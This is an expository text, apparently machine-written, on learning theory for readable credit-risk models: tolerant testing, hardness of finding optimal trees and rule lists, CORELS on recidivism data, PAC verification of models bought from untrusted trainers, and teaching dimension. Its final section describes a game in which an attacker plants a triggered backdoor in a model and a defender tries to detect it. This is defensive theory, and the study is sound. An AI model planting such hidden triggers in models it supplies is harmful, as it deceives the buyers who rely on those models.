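A tolerant tester must accept if the lowest true error in the class is at most ε₀ and reject if it is at least ε, where ε > ε₀. A related task is to estimate that lowest error directly. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) credits Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld with first investigating both tasks, and notes that an agnostic learner can provide the estimate from the same number of examples.

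Suppose the lowest sample error of any 8-leaf tree on the lender's 10,000 records is 8%. The tree with the lowest true error then has a sample error of at least 8%. Its margin is, as before, only 1.4 points, so its true error is at least 6.6%. For an upper limit, she can test the tree she found on 10,000 fresh records. If it errs on 9% of them, its true error is at most 10.4%, and the best tree's true error is no higher. At 95% confidence, the lowest true error of any 8-leaf tree is therefore between 6.6% and 10.4%. The lower limit requires finding the lowest sample error in the whole class, which is a hard search problem.

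The general lower bound of d/log d also applies to tolerant testers, and Blais and colleagues prove that it holds even if the tester can choose inputs and ask for their labels. A lender can't do this, because she can't observe whether an invented borrower would repay.

With assumptions about the inputs, an estimate can again take far fewer examples than learning. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) first considers numeric labels and estimates how much of their variation the best linear formula could explain. If the d features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and extreme values are not too common, on the order of √d examples are enough. The average over pairs used to test for a halfspace also works here, because its expected value is the share of variation that the best linear formula explains. With 20,000 features and 2,000 examples, the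 noise in the estimate is about 10 percentage points, although 2,000 examples are too few to learn an accurate formula.

They obtain a similar result for yes/no labels, where about √d examples are enough to estimate the error of the best halfspace. This result needs stronger assumptions: the inputs are Gaussian, the two labels are equally common, and the probability of each label is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the features. They propose, for example, that a data seller could give a buyer a sample too small to train on but large enough to show what the full dataset would be worth.

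If the features may be correlated in unknown ways, the number of examples needed depends on how extreme the correlations can be. With suitable limits on the correlations and the weights, this number still grows more slowly than d, but only slightly more slowly if the estimate must be accurate. Kong and Valiant prove that without such limits, it takes on the order of d examples even to distinguish labels that follow a linear formula exactly from labels that are pure noise. A buyer with a smaller sample is therefore relying on assumptions about how the features are correlated.

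## Finding the best readable model and proving that it is the best

The earlier estimate that every 8-leaf tree errs on at least 6.6% of borrowers assumed that the lender had found the 8-leaf tree with the lowest error on her sample. Her 10,000 records are enough to make that lowest error informative. But her program has to find this tree among about 1.4 × 10^14 candidates, and to prove that the tree is the best on those records, it has to show that none of the others does better. For some readable classes, there is probably no fast way to find the best model, even when a model in the class fits every record.

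### Three-term formulas

A three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) is a formula with three terms joined by "or". For each of 20 features, a term can include the feature, include its negation or leave it out, so there are 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28, possible formulas. By the union bound, a formula that fits 6,900 records has a true error of at most 1%, with 95% confidence.

Finding a formula that fits can be as hard as colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. A map can be turned into loan records by giving each country its own yes/no question. Each country also gets a defaulter, who answers no to that country's question and yes to all the others. Each pair of neighbours gets a repayer, who answers no to those two countries' questions and yes to the rest.

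Suppose someone has coloured the map red, blue and green. The red term requires a yes for every country that is not red, and the blue and green terms are built the same way. A red country's defaulter satisfies the red term, because the term leaves out the only question she answered no. No repayer satisfies it, because two neighbours cannot both be red, so the term includes at least one question he answered no. The three terms together therefore fit every record.

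Conversely, any formula that fits the records gives a colouring, because we can colour each country according to a term that its defaulter satisfies. Suppose two neighbouring countries shared a term. That term could not require a yes to either country's question. It also could not require a no to any question, because at least one of the two defaulters said yes to each. The repayer for that pair would then satisfy the term, and the formula would wrongly classify him as a defaulter.

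Three-colouring is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. (An algorithm is fast here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input.) As a consequence, no fast algorithm can learn three-term formulas and return its answer as a three-term formula unless RP = NP, a result that Dziugaite and colleagues credit to papers by Pitt and colleagues and Kearns and colleagues. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists expect.

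The difficulty disappears if the lender gives up the short form. As described at the start, every three-term formula equals a long "and" of statements of the form "u or v or w". Removing duplicates and statements that are always true reduces the 64,000 possible statements to 9,920. A program can start with these and delete each one that is false for some defaulter, leaving only statements that are true of every defaulter. If some three-term formula fits the records, then for each repayer at least one of the remaining statements is false, so the "and" of the remaining statements fits the records too.

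The result may contain thousands of statements, and the same 1% guarantee now requires about 690,000 records instead of 6,900. Turning it back into three terms that fit the records is also hard in general, because a fast method for doing so would also solve the problem of colouring maps with three colours, for which no fast method is known. The lender can still use the long form to rule out a three-term formula quickly, though not to confirm that one exists. If any repayer satisfies every surviving statement, no three-term formula fits the lender's records.

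Allowing a few more terms doesn't make the search easier. Ghoshal and Saket (2019), in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces*, prove that when a formula with only two terms fits the data, it is NP-hard to find any combination of a fixed number of halfspaces that labels even slightly more than half of the examples correctly. So a few scorecards cannot replace the long "and" either. Formulas with a single term are easy to learn.

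### Noisy labels

If some halfspace fits every record, linear programming finds one quickly. On real loan data, the lender wants the halfspace with the fewest mistakes, and finding it has been known to be NP-hard since 1978. Later papers showed that even getting close to the best is hard, at first only when a program had to come within a fraction of a percent of the highest possible number of correct labels. In 2006, Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman and colleagues, proved the strongest possible version of this result. Even if some halfspace labels 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard. Giving every example the more common label already gets at least 50% right.

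Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues showed in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) that the problem stays this hard even when a single "and" of conditions labels 99% of the examples correctly. Every such "and" is a rule list with one condition per rule, and every such list is a halfspace, so the best rule list is just as hard to approximate. The quick procedure described earlier for building lists works only when some list fits perfectly. Adding features for pairs or triples of answers doesn't help, because *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the 2006 result to programs that may return a polynomial rule of any fixed degree.

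These theorems assume only that P ≠ NP, meaning that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. Feldman and colleagues first sketch their proof using the Unique Games Conjecture, a stronger assumption about a type of labelling puzzle, and then give a proof that avoids it. An OpenAI model has since proved the conjecture, one of the October 2026 results described in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

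The hard datasets have wrong labels in the most misleading places. If each label is instead flipped independently with the same probability, fast algorithms can learn halfspaces and rule lists. Loan data probably fall in between, because some kinds of borrower are much harder to predict than others, but nobody chooses which borrowers default in order to mislead the lender. A program may therefore do well on the lender's records even though no fast program can do well on every dataset.

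### The smallest tree

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal decision tree for a dataset is NP-hard when a single question may involve several features. Later work proved the same for ordinary trees learned from random examples.

A learner might do better if it could choose inputs and ask for their labels. The lender can't do this, but a company that wants to convert its neural network into a tree can, because it can get the network's prediction for any input. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) showed in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that finding a tree of the smallest size is NP-hard even with such queries, and even if the tree may be wrong on a small fixed share of the distribution. It is still hard if the learner is given the target function written out as a larger tree. The same proof rules out fast testers for trees, however few examples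 they need.

The proof starts from the problem of choosing as few towns as possible so that every road on a map has a chosen town at one end. Each town becomes a yes/no feature, and the label is 1 exactly when a road joins two towns whose features are both yes. A tree can compute this label by testing the features of the chosen towns one at a time. If they are all no, no road can join two yes towns, so the tree predicts 0. Choosing fewer towns makes this path shorter and the tree smaller. For n towns, m roads and a smallest choice of k towns, the smallest tree has between k + m and k + m + mn leaves. The mn term could hide the effect of k, so Koch and colleagues modify the function to multiply k + m without changing mn.

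A lender might settle for a tree twice as large as necessary. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that finding such a tree is also NP-hard, as it is for any other constant factor. They combine several copies of the function, each with its own features, and set the new label to 1 when an odd number of copies have the value 1. This multiplies the gaps between tree sizes, so two cases that differ by 1% for one copy differ by a factor of two for 70 copies.

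For learners that see only random examples, some stronger hardness results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in subexponential time. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. If the disproof is correct, those results no longer rule anything out, though their conclusions could still be true. Results that assume only RP ≠ NP are unaffected.

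### Why a short model can still be found

In the hard cases for trees, the number of leaves grows with the number of features. If the lender keeps her cap at 8 leaves, the number of trees grows only as the seventh power of the number of features. Similarly, limiting each term of a three-term formula to at most three conditions cuts the number of formulas over 20 features from 4 × 10^28 to about 10^12.

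The lender's program can find the best tree without examining every tree, because once the first question has split the borrowers, mistakes in one branch do not depend on the questions in the other. The program can find the best subtree for each group of borrowers once and reuse it wherever that group appears. In an 8-leaf tree, at most six answers define any group that still needs a question. With 20 features, there are about 3 million such groups, which an ordinary computer can handle, so the lender can find the lowest sample error in her class exactly and confirm her lower limit of 6.6%. With 400 features, there would be about 350 trillion groups.

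This method is called dynamic programming. Newer solvers for optimal trees, such as MurTree and GOSDT, combine it with bounds that let them discard many groups without solving them.

### A certified rule list for recidivism

Angelino and colleagues built a program called CORELS that finds the best rule list for a dataset and proves that no other list scores better. A list's score is its sample error plus a penalty λ for each rule, and lower scores are better. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by more than half a percentage point to be worth adding.

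The program builds lists from the top down, using a method called branch and bound. Each rule applies only to records that no earlier rule covers, so later rules cannot correct earlier mistakes. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33%, which gives it a score of 34.5%. If the first two rules of another list already mislabel 34% of all records, that list will score at least 35%, whatever rules follow. The program can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules. When no remaining beginning could lead to a better score, the best list found is optimal.

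Two further shortcuts eliminate much of the search. If several people have identical features but different outcomes, every list gives them all the same prediction and so makes at least as many mistakes as there are people in the smaller group. The program can count those mistakes in advance. When it has tried the same set of rules in several orders, it keeps only the best order.

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, where courts used a proprietary tool called COMPAS to score the risk that a defendant would reoffend. CORELS chose from about 122 conditions, each combining at most two facts about age, sex and criminal history. It trained on nine tenths of the records and predicted who in the remaining tenth would face a new charge within two years. The researchers did this ten times so that every record was tested once.

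On seven of the ten training sets, the optimal list predicted reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Average accuracy over the ten tests was 66.5% for the optimal lists and 66.0% for COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than 130 questions. The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets. Neither method is very accurate, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 54% of the time.

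CORELS typically found the best list within a second and took about a minute to prove that it was the best. In one run it examined 28 million beginnings of lists, whereas trying every list of up to ten rules would have taken an estimated 21 million years. When the shortcut for people with identical features was turned off, the program ran for more than two hours without finishing.

The time also depends on how short the list has to be. On 29,595 records of police stops in New York, with 46 conditions to choose from, a penalty of 4 percentage points per rule led to two-rule lists, and the proof took 0.6 seconds. With a penalty of 0.25 points, the lists had six to ten rules and the proof took 27 minutes. For larger datasets, the sampling method of Pellegrina and Vandin is up to 100 times faster than exact search, but it guarantees only with high probability that the list is close to the best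 on the full data.

The proof covers only lists made from the chosen conditions and scored with the chosen penalty on the training records. It does not show that the list is fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer criminal records. Anyone can quickly count the list's mistakes, but to confirm that no other list does better, an outsider would have to repeat the search or trust the program.

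### Many models that are nearly the best

On the other three training sets, the optimal list had a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, the best list predicted reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences and for people under 25 with two or three. This list was about as accurate as the others, and it was the same on all ten training sets. The prediction for a defendant can therefore depend on which list is chosen, even when the lists are almost equally accurate.

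Researchers call the set of near-best models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Arslan and colleagues' count of more than 10^12 trees, mentioned at the start, can exaggerate how much the models differ, because two trees that apply the same tests in a different order may label everyone identically.

Chance can easily determine which of these models has the lowest sample error. Suppose two trees disagree on 10% of borrowers, and one has a true error 0.2 percentage points lower than the other. On 10,000 records, the worse tree will make fewer errors about a quarter of the time. So a proof that one tree has the lowest sample error gives the lender little reason to prefer it to a near-equal tree that uses fewer sensitive questions. If she chooses among them on other grounds, the margin for the whole class still applies to the one she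 picks.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, one of the creators of CORELS, has argued that people should stop assuming that readable models are less accurate. Semenova and Rudin give a theoretical reason based on Rashomon sets. If a large class contains many models that are nearly the best, some of them are probably simple. Suppose one model in a million is nearly the best, and 10 million simple models are scattered through the class at random. Then the chance that none of the simple models is nearly the best is about 1 in 22,000.

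Simple models are not a random sample of all models, however, so they can all fail in the same way. If the label depends on whether the number of yes answers is even, every 8-leaf tree fails, although an unrestricted table could classify everyone correctly. A large Rashomon set is a good reason to look for an accurate readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

The recidivism data support Rudin's view. Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with eight other learning algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. But the columns of that dataset, such as age and prior offences, already have a clear meaning, so the result gives little reason to expect a short rule over the individual pixels of a photograph to work as well.

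Exact search also makes such comparisons fairer. Nobody had shown that the loan scorecard of Lumadjeng and colleagues was the best possible, so its poor ranking of borrowers might have come from how they built it. If a solver proves that even the best scorecard does badly on the training records, the lender knows she needs a different class of model or better features.

Both sides can find real examples, because restricting the search to readable models sometimes reduces overfitting by enough to outweigh the higher error of the best model available. Dziugaite and colleagues add that this advantage can disappear when a model in the larger class fits the training data perfectly, because zero sample error gives a much tighter bound on true error. Suppose it takes 470 bits to specify a model in the larger class, ten times as many as for an 8-leaf tree. If one of these models makes no mistakes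 on 10,000 training records, its true error is at most 3.3%. For an 8-leaf tree that makes some mistakes, the bound is its sample error plus 4.3 percentage points.

They also describe computing time as a separate drawback of readability. Requiring the short form of a three-term formula does not lower the best possible accuracy, but the lender can still end up without an accurate model because her program may never find the formula.

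## Checking a model trained by someone you do not trust

With 10,000 records and an exact solver, the lender can find the best 8-leaf tree on her sample and bound how much better any other such tree could be. Suppose instead that she has only 1,000 labelled records and buys her tree from a company that says it trained on millions. She can still measure the tree's error, but she also wants to know whether it is nearly as accurate as the best 8-leaf tree for her borrowers, without collecting enough data to train one herself.

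### When the error rate is enough

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a case where checking is easy. Suppose the buyer knows that some model in the class has a true error of at most ε/2. Any model with an error of at most ε is then within ε of the best, so she only has to measure the error rate of the company's model. This takes on the order of 1/ε² fresh examples, whatever the VC dimension d, while learning such a model takes at least on the order of d/ε. If the company's tree makes no mistakes on 300 fresh records, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most 1%.

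If the tree errs on 15% of borrowers, it may be excellent or poor for its class. To find out which, the lender has to learn something about the lowest error any tree in the class achieves.

Anyone who has a better tree can show it to her, and she can measure its error. It is much harder for the company to convince her that no better tree exists.

### Why a correct computation is not enough

Cryptographers have developed ways for a company to prove that it ran a particular program on particular data, without the client repeating the work. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why such a proof does not show that the resulting model is good. The company may have trained on skewed or poor records, deliberately or by accident, and the proof does not cover where the records came from. A program can also run exactly as promised and still return a bad model, for example when neural network training gets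 stuck.

An exact solver removes only the risk that a correct run will return a suboptimal model for the data it was given. If the company ran CORELS, the rule-list program described earlier, on records from another country, the proof of optimality would still be valid for those records, but the list might be far from the best for the lender's borrowers.

### The two conditions for verification

Goldwasser and colleagues call their alternative PAC verification. A trainer and a buyer (the "prover" and the "verifier" in the literature) each have access to the distribution D, in the simplest case through random examples. They exchange messages, and the buyer finally either rejects or keeps a model h. With L_D(H) for the lowest true error in the class H, the protocol must satisfy two conditions:

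- Completeness: if the trainer follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the buyer keeps a model with L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε.
- Soundness: whatever the trainer does, with probability at least 1 − δ the buyer either rejects or keeps a model that satisfies the same inequality.

A useful protocol needs both soundness and completeness, because a buyer who rejects every model satisfies soundness and one who accepts every model satisfies completeness. Soundness must hold even if the trainer has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution D exactly, but the trainer must not see the buyer's examples. The protocol is worth running only if the buyer needs fewer examples than she would to learn a model alone.

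The rules "predict default if the loan is larger than t" show how a trainer can prove that every model in a class does badly. Suppose the company claims that 8% of records are loans below $5,000 that defaulted, and another 8% are loans above $10,000 that were repaid. If t is $5,000 or more, the rule mislabels all the small loans that defaulted. If t is lower, it mislabels all the large loans that were repaid. Every rule in the class therefore errs on at least 8% of records. The lender can check both percentages on her own records without trusting the company.

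The lower bound from this kind of certificate may be only half the lowest error, so the certificate guarantees that a model's error is at most twice the lowest, plus ε. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to rules that divide the line into d segments and use a separate threshold in each. For a fixed ε, the buyer needs only about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Without a trainer, even estimating the lowest error takes at least on the order of d/log d examples.

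### A lower limit for every class

Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that the buyer needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples for every class of VC dimension d. This holds even if the trainer knows the distribution exactly, and even if the buyer may keep a model from outside the class. Learning without help takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so a trainer's help reduces this number by at most a factor of about √d.

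The proof takes d equally common types of borrower that the class shatters and compares two ways of labelling their records. In the first, each label is a fair coin toss, so every model has an error of 1/2. In the second, one labelling of the d types is chosen at random and kept secret, and each record's label agrees with it with probability 1/2 + 4ε. Because the class shatters the types, it contains a model that matches the secret labelling, and that model has an error of 1/2 − 4ε.

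The buyer learns nothing from a single record of a given type, because the secret labelling is itself random. She learns a little from two records of the same type, because their labels agree with probability 1/2 if they are pure coin tosses and 1/2 + 32ε² if they are biased. Among m records, about m²/(2d) pairs share a type, and the extra agreements can be distinguished from random variation only when m reaches the order of √d/ε². A theorem by Paninski shows that no other test needs substantially fewer records.

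Mutreja and Shafer show that a verification protocol would provide a test of whether labels are coin tosses or biased. The buyer plays the trainer's part herself, using invented records with coin-toss labels, and plays her own part with real records. If the real labels are also coin tosses, her imitation trainer is honest, so she will probably keep a model, and its error is 1/2. If the real labels are biased, the imitation trainer is giving her false information, so the protocol's soundness means that she will probably either reject or keep a model with an error of at most 1/2 − 3ε. Fewer than 3/ε² further records are enough to tell the two errors apart. The protocol therefore needs about as many examples as the test, even if the real trainer knows everything, because the buyer can imitate the trainer without that knowledge.

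With explicit constants, the proof gives a lower limit of (0.005√d − 3)/ε², which is positive only when d exceeds 360,000. The lender's trees have a VC dimension of at most 46, so the limit rules out nothing for them. If we ignore the constants, a trainer could save her at most a factor of about 7.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) proves a lower limit on the number of examples the buyer needs. Unlike a limit based on VC dimension, it depends on which borrowers actually apply. Suppose that m is large enough and that, when m typical records are labelled by coin toss, the best-fitting model in the class is expected to match more than a fraction 1/2 + 2ε of the labels. The buyer then needs at least on the order of √m examples, even if an honest trainer has to succeed only for the distribution those records come from, provided that soundness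 holds for every input distribution.

### A protocol for unions of intervals

Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol that achieves this saving in k for unions of k intervals, such as "predict default for ages 18 to 25 and 60 to 70".

1. The trainer divides the range of ages into 12k/ε cells, each containing the same number of its records.
2. For each cell, it sends the buyer the boundaries and two numbers: the share of all its records that are defaulters in that cell, and the share that are repayers.
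3. The buyer rejects unless the two shares in every cell add up to ε/(12k).
4. She sorts her own records into the same cells and tests whether the trainer's table matches the distribution they came from. If the test fails, she rejects.
5. Otherwise she computes the union of k intervals that makes the fewest mistakes according to the table, and keeps it.

The trainer never sends a model, only a coarse description of the distribution, and the buyer finds the model herself.

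The coarse description is enough because a union of k intervals has only 2k endpoints. In a cell that contains no endpoint, the rule gives everyone the same label, so the cell's two shares determine the rule's mistakes there exactly. At most 2k cells contain an endpoint, and according to the table they hold at most ε/6 of the borrowers. Even with the errors in the table that the test may miss, every rule's error according to the table is within ε/2 of its true error. The rule with the lowest error in the table therefore has a true error within ε of the best rule's.

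Step 4 reduces the number of examples the buyer needs. Filling in a table with N entries takes a number of examples proportional to N, but testing a table that someone else supplied takes only about √N/ε². This table has 24k/ε entries, so she needs on the order of √k/ε^2.5 examples. The trainer needs far more, on the order of k²/ε⁴ + k/ε³, because the test may reject even an honest trainer's table if it is slightly inaccurate.

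With 100 intervals and a tolerance of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1), the buyer needs about 3,200 examples to verify the model, and the trainer needs 100 million. Without a trainer, the buyer would need about 10,000 examples to learn a model herself. These figures ignore constants and the confidence level. With two intervals, which is closer to a rule a person would read, she needs about 450 examples for verification but only 200 for learning. On this rough count, the protocol saves her examples only if the number of intervals is greater than 1/ε.

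Bun and colleagues reduce the number of examples the buyer needs to √k/ε², which matches the lower bound. The trainer's description of the distribution only has to give the right error rate for every model in the class, which the buyer tests directly. They do not count the resources the trainer uses or the length of its messages, though they suspect that efficient versions exist.

The buyer's own examples must come from the right source, and a dishonest trainer must not choose them. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) consider this requirement unrealistic for people who buy datasets, because the seller may be the only source. If a dataset has N possible values, a buyer needs about √N samples to verify that they are all equally common, even with the seller's help. Canonne and colleagues show that verifying that the values are far from equally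 common takes only a fixed number of samples, however large N is. The lender is better placed than a data buyer because she cares about the distribution of her own borrowers.

### When the model has to come from the class

For some classes, a trainer's help barely reduces the number of examples the buyer needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class on 2d² inputs from a large random selection of the rules that label exactly half of the inputs 1 and the rest 0. Its VC dimension is at most on the order of d log d, so it can be learned from about that many examples. If the buyer has to keep a model from this class, verification takes at least on the order of d examples, nearly as many as learning.

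In the hard case, the correct label is always 1, and the buyer doesn't know which inputs are common. If all inputs are equally common, every rule in the class is wrong half the time. If the distribution covers only the inputs that one hidden rule labels 1, that rule makes no errors. The buyer cannot tell these two distributions apart until inputs repeat in her sample, which takes on the order of d examples. A trainer who acts as though all inputs were equally common can therefore persuade her to keep a rule that is poor for the actual distribution.

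Checking is hard here only because the model must come from the class. Without that requirement, the model could be "always predict 1", which has no errors, and a few examples would confirm it. Requiring a readable model restricts the choice in a similar way. But this class consists of random rules that nobody could read, and the theorem does not establish whether checking is equally hard for trees or scorecards.

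If the buyer may keep any model and the input always determines the label, the trainer can send her the true labelling rule, and she can check that it makes almost no mistakes. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) proves that with an honest trainer of unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes/no rules. This is consistent with the √d limit, whose hard case has random labels. The result does not help the lender, because borrowers with identical answers can have different outcomes.

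### Trees bought from a company

When features are numeric, each leaf of a tree that predicts default covers a box, such as "aged under 25 and earning $30,000 to $50,000", and the borrowers predicted to default form a union of these separate boxes. Bun and colleagues give the first verification protocol for unions of k such boxes. For a fixed number of features and a fixed tolerance ε, the buyer needs about k^(6/7) examples, up to logarithmic factors, instead of about k. An 8-leaf tree that makes both predictions has at most 7 default leaves, and for k = 7, k^(6/7) is smaller than k by a factor of only 1.3. The number of examples also grows with a power of 1/ε, and the proven bound on that power is already on the order of 1,000 for two features. The protocol therefore has no practical use for the lender's trees.

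Other protocols cover trees over yes/no features, but only if all combinations of answers are equally likely. In one by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer can look up the label of any input, while the buyer has only random examples. She sends the trainer a list of inputs to label, chosen so that she already knows some of the labels and can catch a trainer who lies. The resulting model is a weighted sum of many rules, each about whether the number of yeses in some group of answers is even, so she loses the readable form. A protocol by Gur and colleagues covers rules that depend on at most k features. The buyer needs on the order of 2^k random examples, however many features there are in total. An 8-leaf tree depends on at most 7 features, so 2^k is at most 128. Neither guarantee covers real borrowers, whose answers are correlated.

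Mutreja and Shafer also propose the weaker goal of checking that a model is about as good as a particular training program would have produced on average. This would suit the many programs that build trees quickly without finding the best one. They give a protocol for programs that use the data only through queries about what share of records has some property. It saves examples when the queries in each round divide the records into few groups, but queries about 20 yes/no features and the outcome can divide them into about 2 million.

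The lender can use her 1,000 records to bound how much worse the company's tree is than the best one, without the company's help, because her class is small enough to search exactly. Suppose the company's tree errs on 15% of the records and the best tree her solver finds errs on 12%. At 95% confidence, the margin for a single tree is 4.3 points, so the company's tree has a true error of at most 19.3% and no 8-leaf tree has a true error below 7.7%. The company's tree is then at most 11.6 points worse than the best, a bound that is probably too loose to justify a purchase.

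If she has plenty of records without outcomes, she can get a much better answer by asking the company for the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues call this query delegation, and it works for any class that a program can search. Suppose she sends the company the answers of 10,300 borrowers and asks which ones defaulted. She already knows the outcomes for a random 300 of them, but the company cannot tell which 300. If it gives the wrong outcome for more than 1% of the borrowers, she has at least a 95% chance of catching an error among the 300. If she finds none, she can run her solver on the other 10,000 almost as if she had collected the labels herself, since the wrong outcomes can change any tree's sample error by only about one percentage point. The company must be able to find out what happened to each borrower, as a credit bureau might.

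Two competing companies can reduce the buyer's work further if at least one of them is honest. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), the buyer wants the better of two models and sends both companies the same unlabelled records. Each company reports the true outcomes and the models' predictions. If the reports differ, she checks one disputed item herself and then believes the company that was right about it on all the rest. One lookup is therefore enough to choose a model whose error is within her tolerance η of the better model's. If she cannot look up a chosen case and has only random labelled records, Canetti and colleagues prove that she needs at least on the order of 1/η of them. The method does not show that either model is close to the best in its class, but a competitor who can build a better 8-leaf tree has good reason to submit it.

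## Looking for errors that the training distribution does not show

The last of the four opening questions was whether the lender's tree is right about borrowers who rarely or never appear in her records. More records from the same source are little help, but she can choose which inputs to test, compare her records with the people she will serve, and examine the tree itself.

### A single exception

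Twenty yes/no answers can be combined in 1,048,576 ways. Suppose a class contains the rule "nobody defaults" and, for each combination, the rule "only people with this combination default". Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule in it predicts default for two combinations. If all combinations are equally likely, the class is trivial to learn, since "nobody defaults" is wrong about at most one combination in a million.

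Finding out exactly which rule is right is much harder. A sample of 10,000 random records has only about a 1% chance of including the exceptional combination. Choosing the inputs deliberately hardly helps, because each one rules out only one possible exception. Confirming that there is no exception requires checking all 1,048,576 combinations.

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced a measure for this kind of exact checking, called the teaching dimension. A teacher who knows the right rule picks labelled examples until no other rule in the class agrees with all of them. The teaching dimension is the fewest examples needed to do this for the hardest rule in the class. An auditor who knows what a model should do can use the same examples as a test. If the model belongs to the class and gets them all right, it is right on every input, whatever the distribution.

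The single-exception class has a teaching dimension of 1,048,576. This is the highest possible for a class with that number of rules, because one example can always rule out one rival. Removing the rule "nobody defaults" lowers the teaching dimension to 1, because the exception then identifies the rule. Goldman and Kearns prove that every class with the highest possible teaching dimension contains a rule whose removal has this effect. By contrast, removing one rule lowers the VC dimension by at most 1. Goldman and Kearns also construct classes in which one example identifies any rule, even though the VC dimension is as high as the number of rules allows, such as 10 for 1,024 rules.

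Many readable rules are easy to check exactly. Suppose the right rule predicts default for anyone who rents, has missed a payment and has no savings, and ignores the other 17 answers. Five examples distinguish it from every other rule that joins conditions with "and". Two defaulters meet all three conditions but give opposite answers to each of the other 17 questions, which shows that none of those questions matters. Three repayers each match the first defaulter except on a different one of the three conditions, which shows that each condition is necessary. In general, a rule with r conditions needs r + 2 examples, or one fewer if it uses every feature.

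For rule lists over n features in which each rule tests whether a single feature is a yes, the teaching dimension is between n and 2n − 1. So 39 examples are enough to test the alternating list over 20 questions, on which the perceptron makes at least 6,765 mistakes. The test only works if the model is a list of this kind, which the lender can confirm by reading it. She also needs someone who knows the right answers for 39 invented borrowers.

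### What a cap on leaves rules out

An 8-leaf tree cannot isolate a single combination of answers. That would require a path that includes all 20 questions, and a tree with such a path has at least 21 leaves. No path in an 8-leaf tree has more than 7 questions, so every leaf covers at least 8,192 combinations.

For the same reason, two 8-leaf trees cannot differ on just a few combinations. If they give different predictions for a borrower, her paths through the two trees together involve at most 14 of her answers. Every combination with those answers reaches the same two leaves, so the trees differ on at least 1 in 2^14, or 1 in 16,384, of all combinations. By the earlier formula for a sample without mistakes, about 49,000 combinations drawn uniformly at random reveal the difference with 95% probability. This holds even for two trees from the same Rashomon set with equal sample errors.

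If the lender has both trees on cards, she can compare each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other, 64 pairs in all, instead of sampling. She looks for a pair of leaves that give different predictions and that the same borrower could reach. Sampling is useful when she can't see the structure of one of the trees, for example when a company lets her query its tree but keeps the tree secret.

The 49,000 combinations must be drawn uniformly at random, and real applicants are not distributed that way. A difference that covers 1 in 16,384 combinations might affect a third of her applicants or none of them. The argument also requires the correct rule to be an 8-leaf tree. If that rule instead has an exception for a single combination, every 8-leaf tree that is right about that combination is wrong about thousands of others.

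A scorecard over all 20 answers gives no such protection. If it adds one point for each yes and predicts default at 20 points, it predicts default for exactly one combination of answers. If the scorecard is limited to seven answers, any combination it singles out covers at least 1 in 128 of all possible borrowers.

### Planted errors

A company that sells the lender a tree could alter it so that it is wrong about one kind of borrower and right about almost everyone else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study such alterations as a game:

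1. An attacker chooses a distribution and an honest model f from the class.
2. Chance draws an input z, the trigger, from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model g from the same class. It must disagree with f on z, but on no more than a share ε of the distribution.
4. A defender receives either f and a random input or g and the trigger z, and has to decide which.

The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it appears, not find it in advance. For a class of VC dimension d and planted errors that occur with frequency ε, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with probability 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or with probability 1/2 if that is higher. A defender with unlimited computing time can therefore detect planted errors reliably if they are much rarer than 1/d.

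To check an input, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect model and trains a new model on them to predict the input's label. Most samples of this size contain no input on which the suspect and honest models disagree, so the prediction usually reflects the honest model. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect model's label. With the constants in the proof, this defence fails with probability at most about 15dε. For 8-leaf trees, whose VC dimension d is at most 46, this bound is about 5% if the planted error affects one borrower in 14,000 (ε = 1/14,000).

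The rarest errors are the easiest to detect, even though they are the hardest to find by sampling. Fitting a model's other answers with a class of low VC dimension rarely requires an unusual exception, so new models trained on those answers will not reproduce it. But an error that affects about 1/d of the distribution can escape detection. If the distribution is uniform over d inputs that the class shatters, and the correct labels are random, changing one input's label produces labels that look equally random.

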